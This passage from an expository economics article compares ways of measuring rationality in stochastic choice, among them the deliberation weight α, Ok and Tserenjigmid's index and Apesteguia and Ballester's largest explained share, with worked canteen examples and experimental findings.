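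The same thing can happen when intuition favours the worse options. In an example from Masatlioglu and Vu, the Luce weights are 0.01, 0.39 and 0.60 from best to worst. The index is 0.57 for a person with an α of 0.40 and 0.52 for a person with an α of 0.55.

### Rational on each occasion, inconsistent overall

Economists often treat the random utility model as the stochastic version of rational choice, because the chooser always takes the best option by some ranking. Ok and Tserenjigmid accept this for a crowd in which each person has one ranking, but not for an individual. They describe a politician who tosses a coin each time to decide whether to speak as a republican or as a socialist. The politician's choices fit the model exactly, but few people would call them rational.

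Their index gives the lowest possible score to a simple case of this kind. The colleague described earlier follows the ranking soup, pasta, salad half the time and its reverse the other half. The colleague takes pasta half the time when the only alternative is soup, and half the time when it is salad, so pasta is acceptable in both pairs at every threshold. But the colleague never takes pasta from the full menu, so the second condition fails at every threshold and the index is 0.

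The score is 1/3 whether the colleague deliberates on 40% or 60% of days, because the index does not distinguish the deliberate ranking from the intuitive one. But if the two rankings do not put any three options in exactly opposite orders, the score is 1 whatever the weight. The index depends on how the two rankings differ as well as on how often the person uses each.

The index can also give very low scores to people whose choices hardly vary. Ok and Tserenjigmid applied it to two experiments, one by Amos Tversky and one by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues, in which a total of 26 people chose 20 times from every pair of five gambles. Nine got a perfect score and three scored below 0.2. In a third experiment, by Paul Feldman and John Rehbeck, 144 people faced 79 pairs, and 122 of them scored 0. Most of these people tended to choose one option from a pair with probability 1, and one cycle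 among such choices is enough for a score of 0, however sensible the rest are. Ok and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that their method is not suited to comparing people whose choices never vary.

### The largest share a ranking can explain

A measure closer to α comes from Apesteguia and Ballester (2020), in *Separating predicted randomness from residual behavior*. They divide the observed choice probabilities into a part that a model explains and a remainder that can take any form:

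ρ = L × (the model's probabilities) + (1 − L) × (the remainder)

Their measure is the largest possible L. The remainder cannot have negative probabilities, so L can be at most the smallest ratio of observed to predicted probability across all options and menus. If the model is one fixed ranking, it predicts the top option with probability 1, so the measure is the person's lowest frequency of choosing the top option across menus, under the ranking that makes this frequency as high as possible.

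The DST formula is itself a division of this kind, with α as the share of the fixed ranking and the Luce rule as the remainder. The largest share therefore cannot be smaller than α, and it is always a little larger because intuition sometimes picks the best option on every menu. In the example with the menu {y, z}, the person with α at 0.60 chooses the best option least often on that menu:

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.05/0.75 = 0.627

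The figure is 0.58 for the person with α at 0.55. Unlike the swaps index, this measure puts the two in the right order, and it does not depend on how often each menu comes up. α is stricter because it does not attribute to the ranking choices that the Luce rule would have produced anyway.

When intuition is bad, the largest share can go wrong in the same way as the swaps index. Someone with these Luce weights who never deliberates gets 0.70, because the ranking z, x, y explains that much of their behaviour. The next table compares all four measures for three people with the canteen regular's Luce weights, assuming the four menus are equally common.

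| Measure | Never deliberates | Regular | Always deliberates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation weight α | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Swaps index (lower is more rational) | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Ok and Tserenjigmid's index | 1 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Largest share for one ranking | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1 |

All four measures agree on the person who always deliberates. The other two people differ in α, but they score almost the same on the swaps index and the largest share, and Ok and Tserenjigmid's index ranks them in the opposite order from α.

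Researchers can calculate the largest share for any model, which gives it a practical advantage over α. Apesteguia and Ballester did so for the pooled choices of 87 people between pairs of lotteries. One fixed ranking accounts for 51% of the data, the tremble model for 68%, the Luce rule for 74% and a random utility model with varying attitudes to risk for 78%. The DST model can come arbitrarily close to the Luce rule, so it must account for at least 74%. But because the choices are pooled, the 51% could reflect differences in taste between people who are each perfectly consistent.

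### If deliberation makes mistakes

α measures how often a person chooses well only if deliberation finds the best option. Experiments on reasoning suggest that it sometimes fails, since people who think again occasionally replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose deliberation succeeds half the time and the person otherwise falls back on intuition. Someone who deliberates on 80% of days then makes the same choices as someone who deliberates on 40% of days and never fails, and α is 0.4 for both. This does little harm if the aim is to judge the quality of choices, but it would mislead a researcher who wanted to know how much people think.

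Systematic mistakes are a more serious problem, because a person who always follows a ranking based on a false belief still has an α of 1. Masatlioglu and Vu allow for this by introducing a benchmark ranking, which could stand for what is really good for the person. They prove that if two people have the same α and Luce weights, the first person's choices are better by the benchmark exactly when the first person's ranking agrees with the benchmark on every pair where the second person's ranking does.

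Their result about raising α does not extend to a benchmark that differs from the person's own ranking. Suppose the regular ranks salad first, unaware that the dressing makes them ill, and the correct order is soup, pasta, salad. Raising α from 0 to 0.4 then increases the share of salad, the worst dish, on the full menu from 20% to 52%.

The value of α also depends on which ranking a researcher attributes to deliberation. The people who chose between delayed payments look fairly rational if the researcher assumes that deliberation favours earlier payments, but hardly rational if the researcher assumes that it favours larger ones.

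### People without one ranking

The definition of rationality as following one ranking is also open to dispute. Ok and Tserenjigmid borrow an example from Tversky about a New Yorker who can't decide between trips to Paris and Rome and tosses a coin. The travel agent then takes a dollar off the Paris trip. The traveller certainly prefers the cheaper Paris trip to the original one, but still can't decide between Paris and Rome, so they toss a coin again.

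No complete ranking explains the traveller's choices, since an extra dollar would decide between Paris and Rome if they were exactly equal in value. Ok and Tserenjigmid's index still gives the traveller a perfect score, because it allows preferences that don't rank Paris against Rome. They note that requiring complete preferences would give the traveller the worst possible score, which they call absurd.

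α has no room for such a person, or even for simple indifference. Someone who likes all the options equally and picks at random from every menu is following the Luce rule with equal weights. Their α is 0, the same as that of a person who has a clear favourite but never thinks about it. The objection that indifference looks irrational under the swaps index therefore applies to α as well.

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation and stochastic choice*, add another reason why a sensible person's choices might vary. Someone who knows which option they like best may occasionally try a different one. A canteen customer who eats the best dish on 60% of days and samples the menu on the others could fit the DST model with an α of 0.6. On the other 40% of days, the customer would be learning about the other dishes rather than making mistakes. Similarly, some people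 deliberately mix their answers to hedge. For all of these people, a lower α reflects an aim other than always taking the same best option.

### When intuition is good enough

Another reply accepts that people have a ranking but denies that they should always deliberate to follow it. Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists who study ecological rationality judge a way of choosing by how well it works in the environment where people use it. A simple rule that suits its environment can be more rational than careful optimisation, especially when information is scarce or thinking takes time that a person could use better.

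For a simple version of the argument, suppose that salad is worth 2 to the canteen customer, soup 1 and pasta 0. The gain from deliberation is the value of the best dish minus the average value of the dish intuition would pick. The table shows this gain for the Luce weights of the regular and of the newcomer with good intuition.

| Menu | Gain with the regular's intuition | Gain with the newcomer's intuition |
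|---|---|---|
| Soup, pasta, salad | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Soup, pasta | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Soup, salad | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Pasta, salad | 1.20 | 0.12 |

If deliberating has a disutility of 0.5 each time, the regular should deliberate on every menu except soup and pasta, and the newcomer should never deliberate, so the newcomer's best α is 0. Masatlioglu and Vu's dominance result still holds, because the newcomer would choose slightly better dishes by deliberating, but it compares only the dishes and leaves out the disutility of deliberating.

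A defender of α could answer that it concerns only whether people choose what they rank highest, which is a different virtue from spending effort wisely. The distinction is reasonable, but it concedes that a person with a lower α may be managing their life better. The ecological account also has a difficulty, because it needs an outside standard of success, such as health or money, and choice frequencies do not supply one.

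In experiments with gambles, expected winnings can serve as a standard of rationality. By that standard, the people in the Warwick experiments became more consistent with practice but not more rational.
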